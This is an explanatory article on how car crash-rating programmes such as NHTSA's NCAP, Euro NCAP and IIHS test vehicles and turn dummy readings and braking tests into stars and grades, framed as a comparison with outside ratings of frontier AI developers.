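# Consumer crash ratings as informal harmonization of car safety tests, compared with outside ratings of frontier AI developers

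## Legal minimums and consumer crash ratings

A New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP) crashes new cars under fixed conditions and publishes the results so that buyers can compare models. The United States started the first one at the end of the 1970s. Similar programmes now operate in Europe, Japan, Australia, China, South Korea, India, Latin America and South-East Asia. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by car insurers, does much the same job. All of these bodies follow published protocols that specify how their staff run and score each test. None of them can stop a manufacturer from selling a car.

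Governments set a legal minimum, the safety performance a car must have before it may go on sale, and enforce it in one of two ways. Under type approval, used in Europe and many other places, an authority approves a vehicle type before any are sold. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a car meets the federal standards and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the government's road-safety agency, checks afterwards. NHTSA checks only a limited number of models, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review of the American rating programme by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A manufacturer whose car fails a check faces civil penalties, lawsuits and perhaps an expensive recall.

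Either way, a car passes or fails. Suppose the law lets the chest of a crash-test dummy compress by at most 50 millimetres in a given crash. A car that measures 49 and one that measures 25 both pass, and the legal result doesn't distinguish between them. Hobbs and McDonough, in *Development of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP)*, a 1998 paper from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, argued that such a minimum keeps bad cars off the market but gives manufacturers no reason to build well above it. European buyers could not look up the margin, because the results of the legal crash tests were unpublished until 1997, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017).

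The American programme's frontal and side crash tests have no minimum performance level, as GAO noted, so a car cannot fail them and is judged only against its rivals. Such ratings require wider testing than a legal minimum does. An agency can enforce a minimum by testing a sample of cars, because the threat of a check encourages manufacturers to comply, but a comparison is of little use if half the cars on sale are missing from it. In the mid-2000s NHTSA had crash ratings for models that made up about 85 percent of new sales, partly because it carried results over from one year to the next when a design had not changed.

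A consumer rating can also be harder to pass than a legal minimum. In its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), NHTSA called NCAP "a consumer information program, not a compliance program" and saw no need for the vast majority of cars to pass a new assessment on the day it starts. A legal minimum set that way could bar many new cars from sale.

Some consumer ratings are pass or fail, as legal minimums are. For driver-assistance systems, the American programme gives a checkmark or withholds it, but a car without the checkmark is still legal. American law does impose one duty related to the ratings. Since September 2007, manufacturers have had to print the government's stars on the price label in the car's window, though they are not obliged to earn a good rating. NHTSA's *The New Car Assessment Program Suggested Approaches for Future Program Enhancements* (2007) traces this duty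 to a 2005 act of Congress.

### Five miles per hour more

The American programme goes back to Title II of the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act of 1972. Congress wanted buyers to know how models compared in crash protection, how easily they were damaged, and what they cost to repair and insure. The act required the government to publish its crash protection findings in a "simple and understandable form". NHTSA set up NCAP six years later.

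Joan Claybrook, who ran the agency at the time, told the story forty years later in a speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road-safety partnership. The federal standard for frontal crashes tested cars at 30 mph. Claybrook wanted a higher speed, but raising it was politically impossible because the government had only just issued its airbag rule, which used the same 30 mph test, after ten years of controversy. Two of her engineers, Jim Hackney and Ken Digges, suggested crashing the cars at 35 mph anyway and giving the results to the public.

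She recalled that a conversation in the spring of 1978 with Pete Estes, the president of General Motors, convinced her. He admitted that his company tested its cars for the 30 mph standard at 31 mph. She had assumed a margin of 4 or 5 mph, enough to cover the variation between cars from the same production line.

The agency had no budget for this, so it used enforcement money and ran its compliance crashes at 35 mph instead of 30. A car that met the standard's limits at 35 would also meet them at 30, so one crash served both purposes. A car that exceeded them at 35 was tested again at 30. This account comes from a participant speaking at a celebration, and its dates are imprecise. Claybrook put the first press conference in early spring 1979, but The Autopian's *I Bet You Don’t Know The What The First Car Crash Tested* dates the first official frontal test to 21 May of that year. GAO dates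 the first crashes to 1978. NHTSA says the programme was founded in 1978 and testing began in 1979, which is probably the safest reading.

Five miles per hour sounds like a small step. But the energy of a moving car is ½mv², half its mass times the square of its speed, so for one and the same car the mass cancels out and only the ratio of the speeds counts:

(35 / 30)² ≈ 1.36

The car hits the wall with 36 percent more energy, which its front end, belts and seats must absorb within the same few tens of centimetres of crushed metal. When NHTSA added a side test for 1997 models, it again took the test in the federal standard and added 5 mph, going from 33.5 to 38.5. This raised the energy by 32 percent, slightly less than in the frontal test because the starting speed was higher. Europe's rating programme later used the frontal test from the new European directive but ran it at 64 km/h instead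 of 56, for about 31 percent more energy.

The American frontal protocol was the government's own compliance test run at a different speed. That made the programme cheap to start and hard to dismiss as arbitrary, since every manufacturer selling in the country already knew the procedure.

### What happens in a crash test

Crash tests use instrumented dummies in place of people. The usual dummy represents a man of average size, about 5 feet 9 inches tall and 170 pounds, and has sensors in its head, chest and legs. Others represent children or small women. For the side test it began in 2003, IIHS chose a dummy about 5 feet tall and 110 pounds because of evidence that women are at greater risk in side collisions.

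An injury criterion is a number computed from the dummy's readings and linked to a probability of injury. The Head Injury Criterion combines how sharply the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts, and the federal limit in 1979 was 1,000. Before NHTSA settled on its test speed, it drove one model, the 1980 Chevrolet Citation, into a barrier at three speeds. The driver dummy's score was 845 at 35 mph, 1,039 at 40 mph and 4,167 at 48 mph. The fastest crash involved not quite twice the energy of the slowest, but the score was almost five times as high because the passenger compartment had buckled. The choice of test speed matters so much because a car's protection can fail suddenly above a certain speed. Tests at 35 mph gave buyers plenty of information, since only four of the first thirteen models NHTSA crashed at that speed kept both front-seat dummies within the federal limits.

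In a full-width test, the whole front of the car hits the barrier. In the American version, a car is towed into a rigid wall at 35 mph to simulate a head-on crash between two identical cars, each going 35 mph. The car stops very abruptly because so much of its structure resists the impact at once, so the test mainly evaluates the belts and airbags.

In an overlap test, only a set part of the car's front hits the barrier. In the classic version, 40 percent of the car's width, on the driver's side, strikes the barrier at 64 km/h (40 mph). Less metal absorbs the energy than in a full-width test, so the main danger becomes the cabin collapsing around the driver's legs and chest. Officials of the programmes that use the overlap test told GAO they think it is closer to real crashes, since most head-on impacts involve only part of the car's front. The two tests require different engineering, and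 a car may do well in one and badly in the other.

Unlike a rigid barrier, a deformable barrier has a crushable face, such as a block of metal honeycomb. It represents the other car, which would also crumple in a real collision. Because the face absorbs some of the energy, the test speed overstates the severity of the crash. Hobbs and McDonough calculated that Euro NCAP's 64 km/h test corresponds to a collision between two similar cars travelling at roughly 55 km/h each. This target drew on the accident research behind the European test, in which a car-to-car crash at 55 km/h covered just under half of the serious and fatal casualties in frontal impacts. At 60 km/h, the share would have been about two thirds. The designers of the tougher consumer test therefore knew that it left out the more severe crashes, which caused over half of these casualties.

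All these frontal tests against a fixed barrier reflect only the weight of the car being tested, so a small car with a good result may still do badly in a crash with a heavy one. NHTSA therefore allows frontal comparisons only between cars of the same class within 250 pounds of each other, and Euro NCAP compared cars only within size categories from the start.

### Who runs the programmes

IIHS is a non-profit organisation that began publishing its own frontal ratings in 1995, based on a 40 percent overlap test that the American government's programme did not have. It rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, while the other programmes use stars. Insurers fund it, and it is not bound by any public procedure. When it designed its side test, it informed the manufacturers and NHTSA beforehand but gave the manufacturers no part in the decision. NHTSA, by contrast, generally publishes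 a proposal and invites comments before it changes NCAP.

Euro NCAP released its first results on 4 February 1997, and manufacturers reacted with hostility. Its backers were the British and Swedish governments, the international motoring federation FIA and an association of consumer-testing groups. By the following year, Hobbs and McDonough report, the sponsors also included the European Commission, the Dutch government and the German motoring club ADAC. Because the funding is both public and private, the governments have limited control. GAO found that they vote on changes but cannot veto them. Manufacturers also pay for some of the tests. From early on, they could fund a test of a model that Euro NCAP had not chosen, provided Euro NCAP was satisfied that the car had not been specially prepared.

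David Ward, who founded Global NCAP in 2011, describes the association in *#NCAP40* as a platform for promoting consumer crash testing worldwide. It also tests cars itself where no local programme exists. In its first results for India, published in 2014, nearly all the cars scored zero stars.

The remaining regional programmes have quite different backers, but none has the power to approve or ban a car.

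| Programme | Started | Who funds or runs it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCAP (Australia and New Zealand) | 1993 | Motoring clubs, Australian states and territories, New Zealand's government, consumer groups (as of 2005) | Independent body with public and private members |
| Japan NCAP | 1995 | National government | Government programme under an appointed committee that includes industry |
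| Korean NCAP | 1999 | National government | Government programme |
| C-NCAP (China) | 2006 | China Automotive Technology and Research Center, a state-owned institute | Programme of a state-owned body |
| Latin NCAP | 2010 | Foundations, motoring clubs, consumer groups | Independent non-profit |
| ASEAN NCAP (South-East Asia) | 2011 | Malaysian Institute of Road Safety Research, with help from Global NCAP | Programme of a public research institute |
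| Bharat NCAP (India) | 2023 | National government | Government programme, voluntary for manufacturers |

Officials in Australia and Europe told GAO that they could change their tests faster because no government had sole control. Consistent with this, some manufacturers complained that they had sometimes received only six months' notice of a change.

### Alike without a law

Many independent bodies rate cars, and each can design its own crash tests, so their ratings have sometimes conflicted. In the early 2000s IIHS gave 27 vehicles its lowest side-impact rating, while NHTSA gave 21 of the same 27 four or five stars. Neither had made a mistake; their tests were different. IIHS struck the car with a barrier shaped like the front of a pickup truck and counted head injuries, while NHTSA used a lower barrier and left head injuries out of its star ratings.

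Yet by then four of the five programmes that GAO compared were running the same frontal overlap test, at the same speed and with 40 percent of the car's width hitting the barrier, and the Australian, European and Japanese programmes used side barriers of the same weight. Governments can adopt common tests formally by agreeing on the text of a regulation at the United Nations and then writing it into national law. The rating programmes went through informal harmonization, in which test methods become alike through copying, agreements between programmes and market pressure, without a treaty or law requiring it.

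There are several decades of evidence on how far that process has gone, what drives it, and whether cars that do well in the common tests really protect people better. These questions have lately become interesting outside the car industry, because outside organisations have begun to grade frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Independent evaluators also test some of the models directly. Like the crash-test programmes, these bodies cannot forbid a product. The question is which of the features that made car ratings work they already have and which they lack.

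## How a crash test becomes a rating

A crash test produces a lot of data in a fraction of a second. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) requires laboratories to sample each sensor at least 20,000 times a second. To turn these recordings into a rating, a programme has to decide how dangerous each reading is and how far a good result in one area can offset a bad one in another. NHTSA, Euro NCAP and IIHS make both decisions differently.

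### NHTSA: from a reading to a risk

The American stars represent a probability of injury. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) sets out the calculation, which starts from four injury criteria for each dummy in the frontal crash. For the head, the agency uses the Head Injury Criterion over the worst 15 milliseconds. For the neck, it divides the force along the spine by a critical force and the bending moment by a critical bending moment, then adds the two fractions. For the chest, it uses how far the ribcage compresses, in millimetres, and for the thigh, the force along the bone.

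An injury risk curve converts each of these numbers into the probability that a person in the dummy's place would suffer a serious injury. "Serious" means level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment). For the thigh and knee, NHTSA counts injuries from level 2. Researchers derived the chest curve from sled tests with human cadavers, and the neck curve from tests that paired pigs with dummies. For a dummy the size of an average man, the chest curve is

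P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(12.597 − 0.05861 × 35 − 1.568 × D^0.4612))

where D is the compression in millimetres. The 35 is the person's age. The risk rises with age, and NHTSA fixed the curve at the rough average of the driving population.

Suppose the driver dummy in some car gives these readings:

| Body region | Reading | Risk of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Head Injury Criterion of 377 | 2% |
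| Neck | Combined load of 0.24 | 6% |
| Chest | Compression of 28.6 mm | 4% |
| Thigh | Force of 2.3 kilonewtons | 1% |

A driver comes through unhurt only if all four regions do. NHTSA therefore multiplies the four chances of escaping injury and subtracts the product from 1:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.06)(1 − 0.04)(1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.1245

The multiplication assumes that injuries to different regions are independent. They probably aren't, because a crash violent enough to break ribs is also more likely to injure the neck. The overall risk would be 6 percent, the figure for the neck, if everyone with another injury also had a neck injury, and 13 percent if nobody had injuries to more than one region. The formula's result is near the top of that range.

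NHTSA rounds the result to 12.4 percent and divides it by a baseline of 15 percent, the average driver's risk among 2008 models in the same test. This gives a relative risk of 0.83, so the driver of this car runs 17 percent less risk than that average. The car gets four stars for the driver's seat.

| Stars | Risk of serious injury | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Under 10% | Under 0.67 |
| 4 | 10% to under 15% | 0.67 to under 1.00 |
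| 3 | 15% to under 20% | 1.00 to under 1.33 |
| 2 | 20% to under 40% | 1.33 to under 2.67 |
| 1 | 40% or more | 2.67 or more |

The agency set the scale so that the average car would fall on the border between three and four stars and roughly the best 15 percent would get five. Under the previous scale, 98 percent of 2007 models had four or five stars for the driver in the frontal test, so the ratings barely distinguished them. Cars had improved. By the new curves, the average driver's risk fell from 30 percent for 1995 models to 15 percent for 2008 models. A fixed baseline also becomes outdated as cars improve, because newer models have less risk than the baseline and cluster at the top ratings. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* (2022) lists a changed baseline, a points system and half stars as possible revisions.

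The bands show where the legal minimum falls on the same scale. NHTSA calculated that a car whose dummy readings were 20 percent below the federal limits would have an injury risk of 52.1 percent. The manufacturer could legally sell this car with a one-star rating on its window.

The curve that converts neck load into injury risk gives almost 4 percent even when the neck carries no load. No design change can remove this minimum, which takes up more than a third of the 10 percent that a five-star car must stay under.

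### From one seat to the whole car

For the frontal rating, NHTSA averages the risk to the driver, an average-sized man, with the risk to the front passenger, a small woman. General Motors had proposed weighting each seat by how often someone sits in it. NHTSA rejected this because the rear seat would then have counted for very little in the side rating, giving manufacturers less reason to protect rear passengers.

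The side rating draws on two crash tests. In one, a moving barrier strikes the car, and in the other, the car slides sideways into a pole beside the driver. In calculating the driver's risk, NHTSA gives the barrier test a weight of 80 percent and the pole test 20 percent, roughly in line with how often such crashes happen. It then averages the driver's risk with that of a rear-seat passenger, which is based on the barrier test alone. The pole test therefore makes up a tenth of the side rating, although it is much harsher. When the agency put six cars through both tests, with the barrier moving somewhat slower than in the rating test, the driver's average risk was 9 percent against the barrier and 64 percent against the pole.

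NHTSA rates rollover risk without using a dummy. It measures how top-heavy a car is by dividing half the distance between the left and right wheels by the height of the centre of gravity. It also checks whether the wheels lift in a hard swerve. A typical car of the time, with a ratio of 1.35 and no wheel lift, had about a 12 percent chance of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash. To combine this figure with the others, the agency assumes that the risk of injury rises as much as the risk of rolling over, which it admits is only approximately true.

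The overall rating is a weighted average of the three relative risks. The weights reflect how belted occupants' injuries divide among the three kinds of crash: 5/12 for frontal, 4/12 for side and 3/12 for rollover. Take a car with 0.83 in both the frontal and the rollover ratings, which is four stars each, and 0.30 in the side rating, the best value among the six test cars:

5/12 × 0.83 + 4/12 × 0.30 + 3/12 × 0.83 ≈ 0.65

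This is below 0.67, so the car gets five stars overall even though it has only four in two of the three ratings. An average always lets strong results offset weaker ones. This suits a programme that aims to estimate total injury risk, because a life saved in a side crash counts as much as one saved in a frontal crash. But a buyer who looks only at the overall stars won't notice a weak spot, which is partly why NHTSA publishes the separate results.

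### Euro NCAP: from a reading to points

Euro NCAP gives points for each body region based on where a reading falls between two limits, and has never multiplied probabilities. A car gets full points at or below the higher performance limit and none at or above the lower performance limit. The lower performance limit is the larger number because a higher reading means worse performance. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* why there are two limits. The first ratings took their lower performance limits from the research committee that had prepared the European crash law, and those values marked only a basic level of protection. Euro NCAP added the higher performance limits to separate excellent cars from adequate ones.

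Chest compression in the average-man version of the Hybrid III, the older of the two main dummy families, shows how this works. From 2015 to 2025 the limits were 22 and 42 mm, and points fell in a straight line between them:

share of points = (42 − reading) / (42 − 22)

A reading of 32 mm earned half the points. Before 2015 it would have earned 64 percent, because the lower limit, the reading at which a car earns no points, was 50 mm instead of 42 mm. Like NHTSA, Euro NCAP used injury risk curves to set its limits. On the curve it used, 22 mm corresponded to a 5 percent risk of serious injury, 42 mm to 25 percent and 50 mm to 50 percent. A car with a 25 percent risk therefore earned some points under the old limit and none under the new one.

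Programmes set capping limits for readings so bad that losing the points for one body region seems too mild a penalty. Under Global NCAP's *AOP protocol 2025* (2025), which covers adult occupants, a car that exceeds a capping limit loses all its points for the test.

Euro NCAP also deducts points, through what it calls modifiers, for dangers that the main criteria miss. The Head Injury Criterion, for example, reflects how hard the head accelerates in a straight line, but concussion also depends a good deal on how fast the head twists. In 2023 Euro NCAP added a criterion for this twisting, DAMAGE, to the driver's head score in the offset frontal crash. Almost no car has exceeded its limits in that test. But when Ellway and colleagues applied the same limits to side crashes, where DAMAGE does not yet count, two barrier tests and 14 pole tests exceeded the upper limit. They are cautious about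 these results because the side-impact dummy's neck does not twist as much like a human neck as they would want.

In 2026, Euro NCAP changed how it adds up the points. Until then, it scored each body region by whichever dummy had done worse, the driver or the front passenger. Now each seat has its own points. In the offset frontal crash, the driver, the front passenger and two child dummies in the back can each earn five points. Euro NCAP divides each adult's five equally among four groups of body regions, so the driver's chest and abdomen in this crash are worth 1.25 of the 100 points for crash protection.

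### Four stages, and the weakest one decides

This new way of counting is part of what Euro NCAP (2025) described as its largest revision since it introduced the overall rating in 2009. The programme now intends to update its protocols every three years. It used to have separate scores for adults, children, pedestrians and driver-assistance systems. The 2026 scheme follows the course of an accident instead, an idea it takes from William Haddon, a physician who for many years headed IIHS. There are four stages with 100 points each:

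- Safe Driving covers the systems that keep the driver attentive, check the seat belts and help with speed.
- Crash Avoidance covers automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane support.
- Crash Protection contains all the crash tests.
- Post-Crash Safety covers what rescuers need, such as door handles that still work and a sheet showing where to cut.

Once fully in force, Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) will require 80 points in every stage for five stars, 70 for four, and so on down to 40 for one. The stage that qualifies for the fewest stars sets the car's rating. Rescue sheets alone are worth 35 of the points in Post-Crash Safety, so a car that earned none of those points could get at most three stars, even now, however well it did in the barrier tests. Two other stages have lower five-star thresholds at first. Safe Driving requires 60 points and Crash Avoidance 70 in 2026,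 rising to 70 and 80 in 2027.

A car can miss a strict minimum by a single point, particularly as Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so that 79.879 becomes 79. To make the minimums less strict, Euro NCAP lets a car use up to five surplus points from one stage to fill a gap in a neighbouring one. Post-Crash Safety is excluded from these transfers. Take a car tested in 2026 with 58 points in Safe Driving, 77 in Crash Avoidance, 84 in Crash Protection and 81 in Post-Crash Safety. It is two points short of the five-star minimum in Safe Driving but has seven to spare in Crash Avoidance, so it still gets five stars. If it had only 70 points in Crash Avoidance, it would get four, because the surplus in Crash Protection is not in a stage next to Safe Driving.

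Euro NCAP says it uses the transfers because they make the rating mathematically more stable and because systems in neighbouring stages sometimes deal with the same accidents. For example, a seat belt and an emergency brake may both save a driver in the same head-on crash. Euro NCAP also uses a weighted average, in which Crash Protection counts for half, but only to choose the best cars of the year.

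A high score can still hide a dangerous result. A car that crushes the driver's chest in a frontal crash might lose no more than 1.25 points in that test and score very well nearly everywhere else. Euro NCAP therefore colours each body region by its result, and a car with a red region cannot get a fifth star. In frontal crashes, this rule applies to the head, neck, chest and abdomen of the driver, the front passenger and adults or children in the rear. In side crashes, it also covers the driver's pelvis. Results from simulations alone don't trigger the rule.

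Two further rules make one score depend on another. A car needs at least 10 of the 20 points for a soft front end before its emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists can earn points in the frontal collision tests, because the two measures work better together. Euro NCAP also checks how well child seats fit and subtracts any shortfall from the required score from the car's Crash Protection score. In 2026 the requirement is 7 points, so a car with 6.5 loses half a point.

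### The crashes behind the Crash Protection score

Ellway and colleagues list the tests that make up the 100 points:

| Test | Speed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Offset frontal crash against a mobile progressive deformable barrier (MPDB) | 50 km/h | 20 |
| Full-width frontal crash against a deformable barrier | 35 km/h | 10 |
| Frontal sled tests and simulations | 35 to 56 km/h | 10 |
| Side crash with a moving barrier | 60 km/h | 15 |
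| Side crash into a pole | 32 km/h | 10 |
| Sled tests and simulations for the person on the far side | Follow the two side crashes | 10 |
| Rear impact, measured on the seats and head restraints | Sled tests at 16 and 24 km/h | 5 |
| Head-shaped impactors against the front of the car | Varies | 10 |
| Pelvis and leg impactors against the front of the car | Varies | 10 |

The MPDB is a deformable barrier on a trolley that drives towards the car. Its weight of 1,400 kg was close to the average for cars that Euro NCAP tested between 2012 and 2018, which was 1,453 kg, but the average since 2019 is 1,803 kg. Most cars now hit a trolley lighter than themselves, which makes the crash less severe for their occupants. A heavier trolley would be a harder test of how well the car protects its occupants, while a lighter one keeps the emphasis on the damage the car does to others, which Euro NCAP also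 assesses in this crash. The working group settled on 1,550 kg from 2029.

The full-width crash test now runs at 35 km/h. Until 2025 it ran at 50 km/h against a rigid wall, a crash that manufacturers now have to pass by law anyway. Ellway and colleagues justify the lower speed with accident research. Many injuries happen in fairly mild crashes, and older people are in fewer injury crashes than younger people but face about twice the risk. A belt that holds a heavy man back in a violent crash may pull too hard on a small, elderly woman in a mild one. The new test therefore uses dummies of a small woman at the wheel, an average man next to her and another small woman in the back. To do well with all three, the car needs restraints that adapt to the person and the crash.

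The limits for chest compression now also depend on age. For the small-woman dummy, Euro NCAP sets the lower performance limit, the compression at which a car earns no points, at 34 mm in the milder crashes (35 and 50 km/h) and 42 mm in the severe ones (56 km/h). It based the first limit on a 65-year-old and the second on a 45-year-old, because the people hurt in mild crashes are more often old.

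### Sleds and simulations

A full-scale crash destroys a car, so no programme can afford one for every body size and speed. A sled test is cheaper. Engineers mount the seats, belts and airbags on a sled and accelerate it in the same way as a real crash would, without crushing a car's front end. Simulations cost less still. In 2026 Euro NCAP began using both for frontal crashes, and they fill in combinations that the full-scale crashes leave out:

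| Crash speed | Driver | Front passenger | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Average man | Large man | Sled |
| 56 km/h | Large man | Small woman | Sled |
| 35 km/h | Average man | Small woman | Simulation |
| 35 km/h | Small woman | Average man | Simulation |
| 56 km/h | Small woman | Large man | Simulation |

A "small" woman here is at the 5th percentile, so 95 percent of women are bigger, and a "large" man is at the 95th percentile of men.

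The manufacturer carries out both sled tests and then simulates the same two crashes. If the simulated dummies behave closely enough like the physical ones, Euro NCAP accepts the other three simulations and scores them. The sleds and the simulations are worth five points each. If the simulations don't match, or the manufacturer supplies none, only the sled tests can earn points. Manufacturers may also submit predicted results for the full-scale crashes, which Euro NCAP checks against its own tests.

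Simulation plays an even larger part in rating protection for the person on the far side, who sits away from the impact and is thrown across the car. Euro NCAP introduced sled tests for this in 2020 and expected its side-impact dummy, the WorldSID, to measure the danger to the ribs, but those measurements proved unreliable when the dummy leans into the next seat. Since 2026, manufacturers have submitted a set of simulated crashes, from which Euro NCAP picks some at random for physical tests. The physical tests check the simulations, and the points come from the simulations. The points depend mainly on how far the head travels sideways, and the other readings are used only to cap the score.

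The WorldSID dummy can also give misleading readings in ordinary side crashes. If its arm lies slightly lower, it presses on the top rib, and in a very small number of cases this has raised the reading from about 20 mm to 40 mm. On the risk curve, that raises the risk from almost zero to 50 percent, although the crash is practically the same. Euro NCAP now allows a different assessment of that rib under strict conditions. The American and European systems both calculate ratings to two decimal places, but those ratings can still contain errors of this size from the dummy.

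A crash simulation can also use a human body model, a simulated person with bones and organs, instead of a simulated dummy. Ellway and colleagues want to use these models for people no dummy represents, such as a woman of average size in a frontal crash. In 2026 manufacturers must submit one such simulation to be eligible for full points in the simulated cases, but its result does not affect the score. Euro NCAP plans to start scoring these simulations in 2029, after checking that the models reproduce experiments with human bodies.

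### IIHS: grades for each test

IIHS gives each crash test its own grade on a four-step scale from good to poor, rather than publishing a probability or a total of points, and buyers see the grades side by side. One test is a frontal crash in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. Within a test, IIHS uses the same scale to grade the dummy's readings for each body region. It also grades how well the passenger compartment kept its shape, so a car can lose marks for a badly deformed compartment even if the dummy's readings happened to be good.

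A car's overall grade in an IIHS test can be better than its lowest component grade. In IIHS's side results for six cars from 2006 and 2007, which NHTSA reprinted in an appendix, the Ford Escape was rated "acceptable" for the pelvis and legs and for the structure, but "good" overall because its other component grades were all "good". Strong results in some parts of an IIHS test can thus offset weaker ones in others, as they can within a stage of Euro NCAP's rating.

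To earn a yearly Top Safety Pick award, a car must get at least the grade IIHS requires in every crash test on its list, so an excellent side result cannot make up for a poor frontal one. The awards also have conditions on headlights and crash avoidance, and a second tier, Top Safety Pick+, requires more. As with a legal minimum, a car either qualifies or doesn't, but IIHS can raise the requirements from one year to the next.

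### One car, three verdicts

Some disagreements between the programmes arise because they assess different things. NHTSA's stars cover crashes and rollover, so missing rescue sheets, which would limit a car to three stars in Europe, don't affect its American rating. Other disagreements arise because the programmes combine test results differently. A car with one weak result among many strong ones may keep five stars from NHTSA, which averages the results, but lose a star or more from Euro NCAP, where the weakest stage sets the overall rating. The same car can miss an IIHS award altogether while keeping its good grades in the other tests.

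The crashes differ too, even where their names are similar. The appendix with the six cars sets IIHS's side results next to those from NHTSA's pole test. Both used the same model of dummy, a small woman in the driver's seat:

| Car | Head, pole test (limit 1,000) | Pelvis force, pole test (limit 5,525 newtons) | Head, IIHS test | IIHS grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 Honda Pilot | 3,464 | 6,649 | 167 | Good |
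| 2007 Nissan Quest | 5,694 | 5,786 | 207 | Good |
| 2007 Ford Escape | 407 | 6,515 | 216 | Good |
| 2006 VW Passat | 323 | 3,778 | 168 | Good |
| 2006 Subaru Impreza | 184 | 4,377 | 325 | Good |
| 2007 Toyota Avalon | 642 | 6,672 | 350 | Good |

IIHS rated all six good, but four exceeded at least one of NHTSA's limits. The two head columns aren't strictly comparable, because NHTSA calculated its values over a window of up to 36 milliseconds and IIHS over 15, but this can't explain a gap as large as the Pilot's. A barrier spreads its force over much of the car's side, while a pole concentrates it on a narrow strip next to the driver's head, so protecting the head depends on whether the airbag covers the right spot. On NHTSA's risk curves, the Pilot's readings correspond to a 91 percent risk of injury to the driver. The pole test counts for a tenth of the side rating, so this would add only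 about nine percentage points to the car's side risk.

Two programmes can judge the same reading from the same type of dummy differently. Suppose the chest of the small-woman Hybrid III compresses by 34 mm in a frontal crash. NHTSA's curve, adjusted for the dummy's smaller ribcage, gives a 14 percent risk of serious injury, which on its own would fall within the four-star band. Ellway and colleagues put the risk at 50 percent, and Euro NCAP gives no points for that compression in a 50 km/h crash. Almost all of the gap comes from the age used to calculate the risk. Changing the age in NHTSA's formula from 35 to 65 raises the risk from 14 to 49 percent.

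## How braking and driver-assistance systems are rated

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car without the driver when a collision is imminent. At its best, it prevents the crash and leaves none to measure, so the rating programmes test it by driving the car at a soft target that it will certainly hit if nobody brakes. They record whether the car makes contact and, in some tests, how fast it is going when it does.

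### One run on the test track

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines 21 kinds of collision. In the simplest, a car approaches a stationary car from behind. At a test speed of 50 km/h, the run begins four seconds before the expected impact, about 56 metres from the target. The moving car must stay within 5 centimetres of its planned line and may exceed the test speed by no more than 1 km/h. Nobody touches the brake pedal. If the car starts braking by itself, the accelerator must be released once the speed has dropped by 5 km/h, because keeping it pressed could override the system. The run ends when the car stops or hits the target.

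The system has less freedom in choosing its moment at higher speeds. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. Dividing this by v gives the latest moment at which it can start braking and still avoid a stationary target, in seconds before the impact:

t = v / 2a

On a dry track, a car can brake at roughly 8.8 m/s². To stop in time, the system can wait until 0.8 seconds before impact at 50 km/h, but must start braking 1.3 seconds before impact at 80 km/h. An attentive driver may still be about to brake or steer around the obstacle at that point, so the system is more likely to step in when it isn't needed. If a car travelling at 40 km/h or more automatically slows by over 35 km/h, Euro NCAP requires the manufacturer to submit a file showing that the system seldom brakes unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

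For approaches to a stationary car at 60 to 80 km/h, the manufacturer can have the forward collision warning tested instead. A robot driver brakes at about 4 m/s², starting 1.2 seconds after the warning. Without automatic braking, the warning would have to come four seconds before the expected impact for the car to stop from 80 km/h. In a similar test, NHTSA's robot reacts after 1.0 second, which at that speed leaves an extra 4.4 metres for braking.

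Euro NCAP also fixes the test conditions. The track must be dry and the air between 5 and 40 °C, with no rain and little wind. Daylight must exceed 2,000 lux, and the car may not drive towards or away from direct sun. Nothing in the background may look like another car. Testers put any settings the driver can adjust, such as how early the warning comes, in the middle position.

### Soft targets

A braking target has to look like a car or a person to the cameras and radar of the car under test, and it has to be soft enough not to wreck anything if the car hits it. The Global Vehicle Target is a full-size imitation of a passenger car. The adult and child pedestrian dummies have moving limbs, and other targets imitate a cyclist and a motorcyclist. Platforms carry the targets along the track at a set speed.

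Even soft targets have limits, so in junction tests with the motorcyclist, the laboratory may let a robot brake if the car's own system has not reacted by the last moment when the car can still stop in time. Because of the risk of damage and the limits of the platforms, Euro NCAP leaves all head-on tests to the manufacturers, who have to support their claims with simulations or their own track data.

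If two laboratories used different dummy targets, a car might brake for one and hit the other. The international standard ISO 19206 therefore specifies the targets, with separate parts for the car, the pedestrians, the cyclist and the motorcyclist. The specification Euro NCAP cites for its motorcyclist comes from a project called MUSE and reflects the average dimensions of a popular class of motorcycle in Europe. ANCAP's *Testing Protocol* (2024) uses Euro NCAP's pedestrian and cyclist targets by name. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) replaced the agency's own target, the Strikable Surrogate Vehicle, with a version of the Global Vehicle Target made by AB Dynamics.

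With similar targets, the American and European pedestrian tests now look much alike:

| Pedestrian | Pedestrian's speed | Car's speed, Euro NCAP | Car's speed, NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking out from the near side | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Adult running from the far side | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Child running out from behind an obstruction | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h, up to 40 in the dark |
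| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 5 km/h | 10–80 km/h, the highest speeds for the warning only | 10–60 km/h |

Both programmes run all four by day and by night, but the headlight settings can differ. For the adult walking ahead at night, both switch off the street lighting. Euro NCAP lets a car use its high beams if automatic high beams are standard, while NHTSA tests on low beam unless the automatic system can't be turned off. A car that depends on its high beams to detect a pedestrian could therefore do well in Europe and fail in the United States.

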